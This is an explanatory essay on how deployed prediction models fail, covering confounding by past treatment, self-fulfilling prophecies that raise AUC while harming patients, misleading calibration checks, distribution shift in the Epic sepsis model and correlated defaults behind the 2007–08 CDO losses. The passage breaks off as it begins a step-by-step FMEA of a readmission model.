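The asthma case is old, but models now in use have the same weakness. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common ways of handling past treatment and finds that each can mislead someone choosing a treatment.

A model can underestimate the risk a person would face without treatment if its developers ignore that some people in the data were treated. British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during those ten years. Someone can therefore have a low score partly because similar people began taking statins, and a doctor who sees it may decide that this person doesn't need them.

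Developers can also include treatment as an input, and users may then switch it on and off to compare the risks. A New Zealand model built from the records of more than 400,000 people gives one hypothetical woman, a smoker on blood pressure tablets, an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes the entry to "no tablets", her predicted risk drops to 8%, but she should not stop taking them. Doctors probably prescribed the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, so taking tablets is a sign of that history.

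Some developers build models using only data from people who received the treatment. Van Geloven's team cites a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 of the studies aimed mainly to help doctors decide whom to put on it. A model built this way contains no information about how the same patients would have done without ECMO.

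### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful model's predictions can appear to improve once it is in use, so monitoring that looks for failing predictions can miss the harm.

Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

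The effect on the AUC can be calculated for a hypothetical group of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with the lower score.

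| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of survivors with the higher score | 60 of 100, or 60% | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Share of deaths with the lower score | 60 of 100, or 60% | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model's ranking accuracy goes up even though twenty more people die. The patients who lost their treatment already had the worse prognosis, so their deaths widen the gap in outcomes between the two groups and make the groups easier to tell apart.

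The general result needs two definitions. A model, together with its threshold, is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. It is *harmful* to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. The proof covers a deliberately simple setting:

- There is one treatment, which a person either receives or does not, and one yes-or-no outcome.
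- The model uses a single feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth.
- In the past, either everybody received the treatment or nobody did.
- The new policy treats only people who score above the threshold, and this includes one group and excludes the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

In this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the model is self-fulfilling whenever treatment does not lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group. If treatment lowers that probability in both groups, the model is not self-fulfilling. They also show that deployment harms a group exactly when the policy takes away a treatment that was helping the group or introduces one that hurts it. The radiotherapy model is both self-fulfilling and harmful. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a high AUC before launch does not protect against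 a harmful self-fulfilling prediction.

Because only one group's treatment changes, knowing the old policy is enough to work out what a change in AUC means:

| Predicted outcome | Past policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (survival), so high scorers are the patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
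| Bad (heart attack), so high scorers are the patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row shows the most common hopeful case. A hospital starts giving a useful treatment to high-risk patients, some of them avoid the predicted heart attack, and the AUC falls. The first row shows the most worrying case, where an organisation uses a poor prognosis as a reason to withhold help that works. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Less treatment may well be right for many of these patients, but the score's accuracy cannot show whether it is.

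"Harm" in these results refers only to the predicted outcome. A patient might reasonably accept a slightly lower chance of surviving six months to avoid six months of severe side effects, but the theorem doesn't account for that preference. It also doesn't cover the usual situation, in which doctors treated some patients and not others. In the team's simulations, where treatment could help one group and hurt the other, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even without extreme treatment effects. The simulations show that the problem can occur without unusual conditions, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals.

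### Why monitoring accuracy can mislead

The readmission example has four scores instead of two, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the AUC behaves the same way. Nobody received the support programme in the past. If it halves the risk of everyone offered it, readmissions in that group fall from 60 to 30 and the model's AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.74. If the programme instead replaces a better follow-up appointment and raises their risk by a third, readmissions rise to 80 and the AUC rises to 0.86. A team that monitors only ranking accuracy would therefore be alarmed when the programme helps patients and reassured when it harms them.

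*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. These figures alone can't show whether the model worked badly in hospitals it was not built for, which is the more obvious explanation, or whether staff acted on its warnings and thereby made the remaining cases harder to predict. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that this second effect could make a useful model score poorly in a study of this kind.

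Retraining can make matters worse. If the cancer centre updates its model with the new records, predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumours drops from 40% to 20%, which makes the decision to stop treating them look more justified. The new records include no treated patients from that group whose outcomes could reveal the mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO machines. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%, and this rules out patients who have had a certain kind of stem-cell transplant. The machines may later improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

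Information is lost even if the original prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw life support from someone who would have died anyway. In both cases, the doctors see a death that matches the prediction and do not learn whether they could have prevented it.

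### What if the model stays calibrated?

Calibration is a better check than AUC in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after deployment. If nothing else has changed, the direction of the error shows that these patients are doing worse. In the readmission example, if the programme halved the risk of patients with a predicted readmission risk of 30%, only 15% would return, and the error would reflect an improvement.

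This leads to the other main result of van Amsterdam and colleagues. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on past data and the organisation uses it to treat the two groups differently. The model stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. The reason is a short equation. If π₀ and π_f are the shares of a group that received treatment before and after deployment, then

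change in outcome rate = (π_f − π₀) × [P(Y₁ = 1 | *x*) − P(Y₀ = 1 | *x*)]

A calibrated score equals the group's outcome rate. If the same score is right both before and after deployment, the outcome rate has not changed. The left side of the equation is then zero, so one of the two factors on the right must also be zero. The researchers conclude that a model that is well calibrated at both times is not useful for treatment decisions, whereas many reviewers would take steady calibration as the best possible sign.

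The conclusion is too strong in one respect, even within this simple setting. A model that identifies pointless treatment is useful, although the recorded outcome does not change. Suppose the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, whom it did not help. Their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects and the centre would have saved money.

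The result is also weaker when there are more than two kinds of patient, because the proof relies on each score belonging to a single group. In a real model, many different people share a score, and calibration constrains only their average risk. Suppose 100 patients score 30%, and half of them live alone. The support programme lowers the readmission risk of those who live alone to 10%, but raises the risk of the others to 50% because they lose their usual appointment. Then 5 patients in the first group and 25 in the second are readmitted. The total is 30, as predicted, so the model is still calibrated even though the programme helped 50 people and harmed 50.

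*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) measures harm by net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms. By this measure, a strictly calibrated model does no harm overall compared with treating everyone or no one, but it can still do harm within subgroups. According to the paper, it is usually impossible to confirm that a model is strictly calibrated, because models with numerical inputs often give almost every person a unique score.

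Other changes can also hide a programme's effect. If a bad flu season would have raised the return rate among patients scored at 30% to 40%, but the programme kept it at 30%, the model would look perfectly calibrated for these patients even though the programme had prevented 10 returns per 100 of them.

Steady calibration generally means that average outcomes at each score have not changed, though individual outcomes may have. If the mix of patients and their underlying risks have not changed either, the organisation has not reduced the total number of bad outcomes. If it introduced the model to reduce them, it should ask why.

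### An accurate warning that may not have helped

A model can also predict well but fail to improve outcomes because nobody has an effective response to its predictions. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, by Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), is the most thorough study of this. Since 2012, Wisconsin had used a system that estimated how likely each public school pupil in grades 5 to 8 was to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 inputs, including test scores, family income and school size, and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the labels to decide which new students to look at first.

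The researchers followed about 215,000 students from eighth grade to the end of high school. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. But the system underestimated students' chances of graduating, and did so more for White students. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80%, the predicted probability was about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that started with the students at highest predicted risk would therefore have reached the White students first.

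Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped students. The system assigned labels by comparing a student's score, with a small margin for error, to a cut-off of 78.5%. Students just above and just below a boundary were almost identical, but one group was labeled high risk and the other moderate risk. If the label led schools to give effective help, graduation rates should jump at the boundary.

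| Change of label | Students near the boundary | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of five points, so they don't prove that the warnings failed. A gain of that size would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. After nearly a decade of statewide use, nobody could tell whether the warnings had produced such a gain or had no effect.

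The design also measures only the effect of a label on students near a boundary, while a state would want to know the effect of having the system at all. If counsellors moved their time from students just above the boundary to students just below it, the design could show a gain even though the total number of graduates stayed the same.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty may have been that schools lacked the guidance and resources to give effective help to students labelled high-risk. They also report discouraging results from earlier randomised trials of such warning systems. In one trial with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students, using a system for a year slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

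The researchers then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, and tested both on about 40,000 students. Each model identified the 11% of students it rated least likely to graduate on time. In the end, 61% of the full model's group and 68% of the other model's group did so. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so a form of help that added five percentage points to the graduation chances of any student not already almost certain to graduate would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

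The argument depends mostly on that "if", which assumes the two groups would respond equally well, and no risk score can test this. The students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better. Targeting by school misses struggling students in successful schools, but it makes other actions possible, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Finding students in need was not the hard part, since five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

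Predictions can help when an organisation connects them to a specific response. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

### What a team can do before deployment

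Liu and colleagues argue that an organisation should treat a predictive model as a change of policy and judge it by comparing what happens to people with what would have happened without it. That comparison includes current practice, in which staff often combine manual rules with their own judgement. A team can begin by recording who received which treatment under the past policy, who decided, and on what grounds. In the pneumonia project, asking which patients went straight to intensive care would have revealed the asthma problem without anyone having to read the model's rules. At the hospital with the readmission model, the record should include the ordinary follow-up appointment, since the new programme might displace it.

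Users also need to know which treatments the people in a model's training data received. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a prediction that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, a heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had already received the heaviest treatment, palliative care may be kinder. In the paper's simulations, one wrong belief held by a perfectly rational user could be enough to make outcomes worse with the model than without it, even when the model was sound. The paper notes that recent reporting guidelines ask developers to describe the treatments that people in the data received, which would leave users with less to guess.

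The team should then name the decision that the model will support and estimate the outcome under each option. Van Geloven and colleagues call these estimates "predictions under interventions". For readmissions, the model would give each patient two probabilities, one with the programme and one without, and the hospital would compare the difference across groups of patients. Data from randomised trials are the best source, although trials are often small and exclude many of the people a hospital sees. With ordinary records, the team has to assume that it has measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, an assumption that easily fails, as the New Zealand model shows. If everyone in the records received the same treatment, as in the radiotherapy example, no statistical method can determine from those records alone what would happen without it.

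The strongest test is a trial of the model in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors or wards access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients of the other doctors or wards. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is a much weaker test. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state began using a risk assessment tool in 2017, but Liu and colleagues warn that such tools are often introduced alongside wider reforms, which makes the tools' own effect hard to isolate.

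Trials can be slow. The readmission model flags 150 of every 1,000 patients, and without help 60 of those 150 (40%) would return. If the programme cut that rate to 30%, the hospital would need about 350 flagged patients with the programme and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Finding those 700 patients would take around 4,700 discharges. Randomising whole wards would require more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

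Caruana and colleagues also note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to obtain cleaner data. No committee should let a hospital send asthmatics home to measure how many die. If the evidence is strong enough to make such a trial unethical, it is also a reason not to deploy a model that would send every asthmatic home. The ethical objection is much weaker for randomising access to a scarce programme of unknown value, since the hospital must leave some patients out anyway.

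A trial can also expose a failure that better estimates would not fix. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. The tool used estimated treatment effects, as critics of ordinary risk scores advise, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

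## What happens when the correlations behind a model break down?

A model can predict the right outcome and lead to a useful action, yet still fail because of a distribution shift, a difference between the cases it is used on and the data it was trained on. Some shifts do little damage. The dangerous ones are correlation breakdowns, in which inputs stop predicting the outcome, or outcomes that used to occur independently start to occur together. A hospital mostly has to worry that its inputs will stop predicting readmission, while a lender also has to worry that its borrowers will all default in the same year.

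### Three ways the data can shift

Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome.

In a covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome for a given kind of case, P(Y | X), stays the same. Suppose the hospital shares its readmission model with a specialist centre where half the patients score 30% and half score 60%. Every score is still right, but the centre has none of the patients whose outcomes are easy to predict.

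In a label shift, the overall frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes, but the characteristics of people with and without the outcome, P(X | Y), stay the same. A bad winter might raise the readmission rate from 10% to 20% without changing what a typical readmitted patient looks like.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines concept shift as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. If a new clinic takes over the care of the hospital's frailest patients, those who score 60% still go home with the same kinds of records as before, but perhaps only 10% of them now come back.

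| Shift | What happens to the scores | AUC (0.82 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate: specialist centre | Still correct | 0.65 |
| Label: bad winter | Too low; 49% of patients who score 30% return | 0.82 |
| Concept: new clinic | Wrong for the patients the clinic treats | 0.75 |

AUC can therefore fall without harm, or stay steady while the scores are badly wrong. Real shifts also tend to be mixtures. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses the wider term "conditional shift" for any change in P(Y | X), whether or not the inputs also change. The scores in the first row stay correct only if the model was right about each kind of patient. If a 30% score was an average of patients at 10% and patients at 50%, a change in their proportions would make it wrong.

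Outcomes take time to arrive, 30 days for a readmission and years for a loan, so many organisations watch for changes in the inputs instead. This cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this in models for tabular data. The researchers swapped the labels of the test cases and left the inputs alone. On nine of ten datasets, the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the detector's ability to notice a change stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift level. When they changed only how common each label was, accuracy barely moved, but the detector often raised an alarm. Swapping labels is an extreme case, but no monitor could have detected it without outcomes.

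### Shortcuts, and models that only look the same

Some models rely on shortcuts, which are inputs that predict the recorded outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected a doctor's opinion, perhaps based on information that was not in the photograph. Using it therefore improved the model's test results, and ordinary validation favours a model with such a shortcut. But a model meant to help make the diagnosis will often be given photographs taken before anyone has marked the skin.

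A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data but rely on different patterns. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained five versions of each of three types of neural network. Versions of the same type differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point for training. On ordinary test data, all 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well a model picks out rare cases.

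The researchers then moved every patient's record to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The timing and choice of tests depend largely on hospital routine. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning, so a test at another hour can mean that a doctor is already worried. After these changes, the 15 versions did worse and their results varied more. Two versions of the same type, with different seeds, changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. The original test results alone would have given a reviewer no reason to prefer one to the other.

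The test is imperfect, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests contain some medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test data. If that result holds up, the developers could have removed one fragile input without losing accuracy. Removing the ink is harder, because a model without it will look worse in validation.

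### The Epic sepsis model

Liu and colleagues cite the poor results of a sepsis model built by Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model after its release in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so in most cases it either gave no alert or added little to what clinicians already knew.

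Much of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 came from a change in what the researchers measured, rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an announcement from the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which, like the surgeons' ink, partly reflect what a clinician already suspects.

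Still, the model's performance varied widely in outside tests, with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

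Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version trains on each hospital's own records, instead of using the same weights everywhere, and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

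The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. The two systems that contributed only large referral hospitals had the lowest AUCs, perhaps because sepsis that starts in hospital is harder to distinguish from the other problems of patients who are already very ill. Staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case within the next 12 hours.

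These results may also slightly overstate the model's performance. The definition of sepsis requires that a clinician ordered antibiotics and a culture, so an alert that prompts both orders can help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

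### When outcomes start to move together

For a lender, every individual prediction can be right and the total can still be disastrous. Suppose a bank makes *n* loans, each with probability *p* of default. Let Dᵢ be 1 if loan *i* defaults and 0 if it does not. The variance of Dᵢ is *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of two loans is the probability that both default minus *p*². Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, define the default correlation, *r*, as that covariance divided by the variance of one loan:

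*r* = [P(both default) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The covariance of any two loans is therefore *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total number of defaults is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of loans:

variance = *n* *p*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1) *r* *p*(1 − *p*) = *n* *p*(1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *r*]

For 100 loans with a 5% chance of default, the formula gives:

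| Default correlation *r* | Chance that one loan defaults if another has | Average number of defaults | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 5 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 5 | 12.1 |

The average number of defaults is 5 in every row. Suppose the bank can survive 12. That is more than three standard deviations above the average if the loans are independent, but less than one if their correlation is only 0.1. Making more loans does not help much when they are correlated. As the number of loans grows from 100 to a million, the standard deviation of the share that default falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.02 if the loans are independent, but only from 7.2 points to 6.9 if their correlation is 0.1.

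Calm years hide this risk. In a hypothetical economy where 2.7% of loans default in nine years out of ten and 25.7% default in the tenth, the long-run average default rate is 5% and the default correlation is 0.1. A bank with data only from calm years would estimate a 2.7% default rate and no correlation. If the next year were calm too, a test on that year's data would appear to support both estimates. Even ten years of records would have about a 35% chance of including no bad year.

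### Mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks built a large business on estimates of default correlation. They pooled loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool, called tranches, ranked by priority. The junior tranche takes the first losses and the senior tranche the last. The senior tranche is safer than the loans or bonds in the pool only to the extent that they do not default together. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. If a senior tranche loses money only when both bonds default, its chance of loss is 1% when defaults are independent and 10% when they always coincide.

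To estimate the losses on a larger pool, banks and rating agencies used a family of models called Gaussian copulas. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes their history. A typical version gives each borrower a hidden random number from a bell curve. If the borrower's chance of default is 5%, the borrower defaults when the number falls in the lowest 5% of the curve. The modeller chooses how strongly the hidden numbers correlate, and this determines how often borrowers default together. The chosen correlation differs from the default correlation, *r*. With a 5% chance of default, a correlation of 0.3 between the hidden numbers gives an *r* of only about 0.1.

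Banks then pooled the riskier tranches of mortgage securities and divided those pools into tranches again, creating a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO). In *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears report that in 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's began to use a correlation of 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, such as subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). It used the same figure for companies in the same industry. The agencies had little data on subprime mortgages, and what they had came from a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. When house prices fell, many borrowers had trouble repaying their loans at the same time.

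Coval and colleagues simulated how errors in estimates of default risk and correlation would affect CDOs. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default, and then built a second-level CDO from the pools' middle tranches. After two rounds of pooling and dividing, a small error in either estimate could cause large losses. When they raised the chance of default to 10%, the senior tranches of the original pools lost about 0.01% of their expected payoff, but the second-level CDO's middle tranche, which had earned the top AAA rating, lost half. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced that tranche's expected payoff by 25%.

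The real losses followed a similar pattern. *Collateral Damage* (2011) counted 727 CDOs of this kind, worth $641 billion when issued, and estimated write-offs of $420 billion, or 65%. Citigroup alone lost $34 billion on them. But Moody's forecast that only 4% of AAA subprime securities from 2005 to 2007, which were mostly first-level, would suffer losses, according to a document on the Chicago Fed's website.

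The copula formula gets too much of the blame for these failures. The estimated default probabilities were also too low, and lenders recovered less than expected from the homes they seized. MacKenzie and Spears blame the way the rating agencies used the models more than the models themselves. At each agency, one group rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs, and the CDO group treated a pool of mortgage securities much like a pool of company bonds.

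### How using a model can break it

The agencies' models also changed the market they were supposed to measure. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its rating software, so banks could check whether a CDO would get the rating they wanted before they sold it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-paying securities that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. Since securities that investors consider riskier usually pay more, these programs in effect searched for risks that the rating model underestimated.

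The same thing can happen to a model that scores people. Suppose a lender finds that 4% of applicants who always pay their phone bill on time default, compared with 12% of everyone else, and starts approving applicants on that basis. It has 1,000 applicants of each kind. Advisers then teach 500 of the riskier applicants to pay their phone bills automatically, which doesn't otherwise improve their finances. The lender now sees 1,500 punctual applicants and expects 60 of them to default, but 100 do. Paying on time has become a weaker sign of low risk because people learned that the lender was using it.

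Adaptation can also benefit the lender. If automatic payments helped people manage their money, some of the 500 would become safer borrowers. Before launch, a team can ask of each input whether people could easily change it, and whether changing it would also change the outcome. The team cannot settle this from past data, because the people in the data had no reason to adapt to a score that did not yet exist.

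Another risk arises when many organisations use the same model. Suppose three lenders' models each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. An applicant rejected by one lender can try another, and if the models' mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If the lenders all buy the same model, all three reject the same 100 in 1,000, although each lender's accuracy is unchanged. The arithmetic is the same as for the senior tranche. A bank can check its own models for shared assumptions, as the bank guidance asks, but it usually knows little about its competitors' models.

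Organisations may keep using a shared model even when they doubt it. Several bank modellers whom MacKenzie interviewed before the crisis disliked the Gaussian copula, and one called it "fundamentally flawed". But accountants and risk managers judged trades by the standard model, so a trader with a better one could appear to be taking reckless risks, and might lose money for years before being proved right. J.P. Morgan's modellers developed the version that became standard, but the bank started using it to value trades only about a year later, because everyone else had. As long as banks agreed on the model, it was good at predicting the prices other banks would set. In 2007 and 2008 they stopped agreeing, and on some days no correlation figure could make the model match market prices.

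Shared models can also lead many people to act at once. Before the stock market crash of 1987, many investors used a strategy, based on a common model, of selling as prices fell. Their selling pushed prices down further, and MacKenzie and Spears consider the strategy at least partly responsible for price movements that were almost impossible under the model. Unlike a self-fulfilling prophecy, which makes a model look right, acting on this model made its assumptions false.

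### What can a team test before deployment?

A random test sample comes from the same place and period as the training data, so it cannot reveal any of these failures. Other tests deliberately make the test data different:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Train on earlier years and test on later ones | Changes that have already begun | A change that has not happened yet, or a risk that appears only in bad years |
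| Leave out whole hospitals or branches and test on them | Dependence on local habits, equipment or record-keeping | Performance at a site unlike any in the data |
| Recalculate total losses with higher correlations | How much the organisation could lose if outcomes moved together | How likely that is |
| Remove or alter suspect inputs | Reliance on a fragile input, and the cost of dropping it | Shortcuts nobody suspects, or that remain in related inputs |
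| Retrain with several random seeds | Whether models with equal test results behave differently | A flaw that all the versions share |

If accuracy drops when a team removes an input, the input may have been a shortcut or a real cause of the outcome, and the size of the drop does not show which. Good results at a hospital left out of the training data are less reassuring if it belongs to the same chain as the training hospitals and follows the same routines. D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 versions of a language model that did about equally well on ordinary test data, and found that a version's result on one stress test was often a poor guide to its result on another. So a readmission model that passes a test on later years may still fail in a different hospital.

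### Can a team predict failure from the new site's data?

A hospital considering a model usually has records of its own patients but does not yet know their outcomes under the model. Ulichney and Coston use these records to estimate how large the model's errors will be there. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In its original hospital, where a fifth of the patients are older, it is wrong for 12% of patients. In a new hospital where three-fifths are older, the estimated error rate is 16%.

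The method also corrects for outcomes that the original hospital recorded for only some patients, for example because doctors ordered a test only when they were worried. Each patient with a known outcome receives a weight:

weight = (share of such patients in the new hospital ÷ share in the original hospital) × (1 ÷ chance that the original hospital recorded the outcome)

The full method adds a second model that predicts the errors directly, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the weights. Ulichney and Coston tested it on records from US intensive care units. With real patients but simulated outcomes, it was the least biased of four methods at three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's. With real outcomes, its error estimates for some conditions were higher than the original hospital's figures, but nobody could check these estimates because many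 patients had never had the relevant test.

All this depends on P(Y | X) being the same in both hospitals, and the available data cannot show whether it is. When the researchers deliberately broke this assumption, every method became more biased as the difference grew. More generally, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that estimating performance without outcomes has no unique answer if the new data may differ from the old in any way at all. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adds that the usual measure of concept shift breaks down where the new site has kinds of patients that the old one did not have, and proposes a well-defined replacement that teams can estimate from real data.

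Other recent methods make different assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that tracks disagreement between models on new cases, and proves that it detects harmful shifts under certain conditions. This should produce fewer false alarms than reacting to every change in the inputs. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to separate changes in the population from faults in the data, such as a broken connection that fills a column with zeros. They recreate both on older cases with known outcomes and measure how much each worsens the model's predictions. Separating the two generally improved their estimates, although the faults in their experiments were simulated.

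Training a model to withstand shifts has been harder. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death in hospitals outside the training data. For now, the most dependable evidence about how a model will perform at a new site is a sample of that site's own cases with known outcomes. A hospital can get one by running the readmission model for a few months without showing anyone the scores, then checking which patients were readmitted. The team would still have to ask about planned changes, such as a clinic due to open next year, because the trial would not reveal them.

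## How does a team list failure modes step by step?

Brainstorming depends on what the people present happen to know. If the only team member who knows that a clinic will open next year is on leave, nobody will ask how it will affect the readmission scores. A premortem, in which a team imagines that the project has failed and writes down why, has the same weakness to some extent. Safety engineers try to rely less on luck by going through a system part by part and asking the same questions about each.

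In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team asks how each step of a process can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team maps who controls what and asks when each control action would be unsafe. We can apply both published procedures to the readmission model, using invented scores and hospital details.

### FMEA, one step at a time

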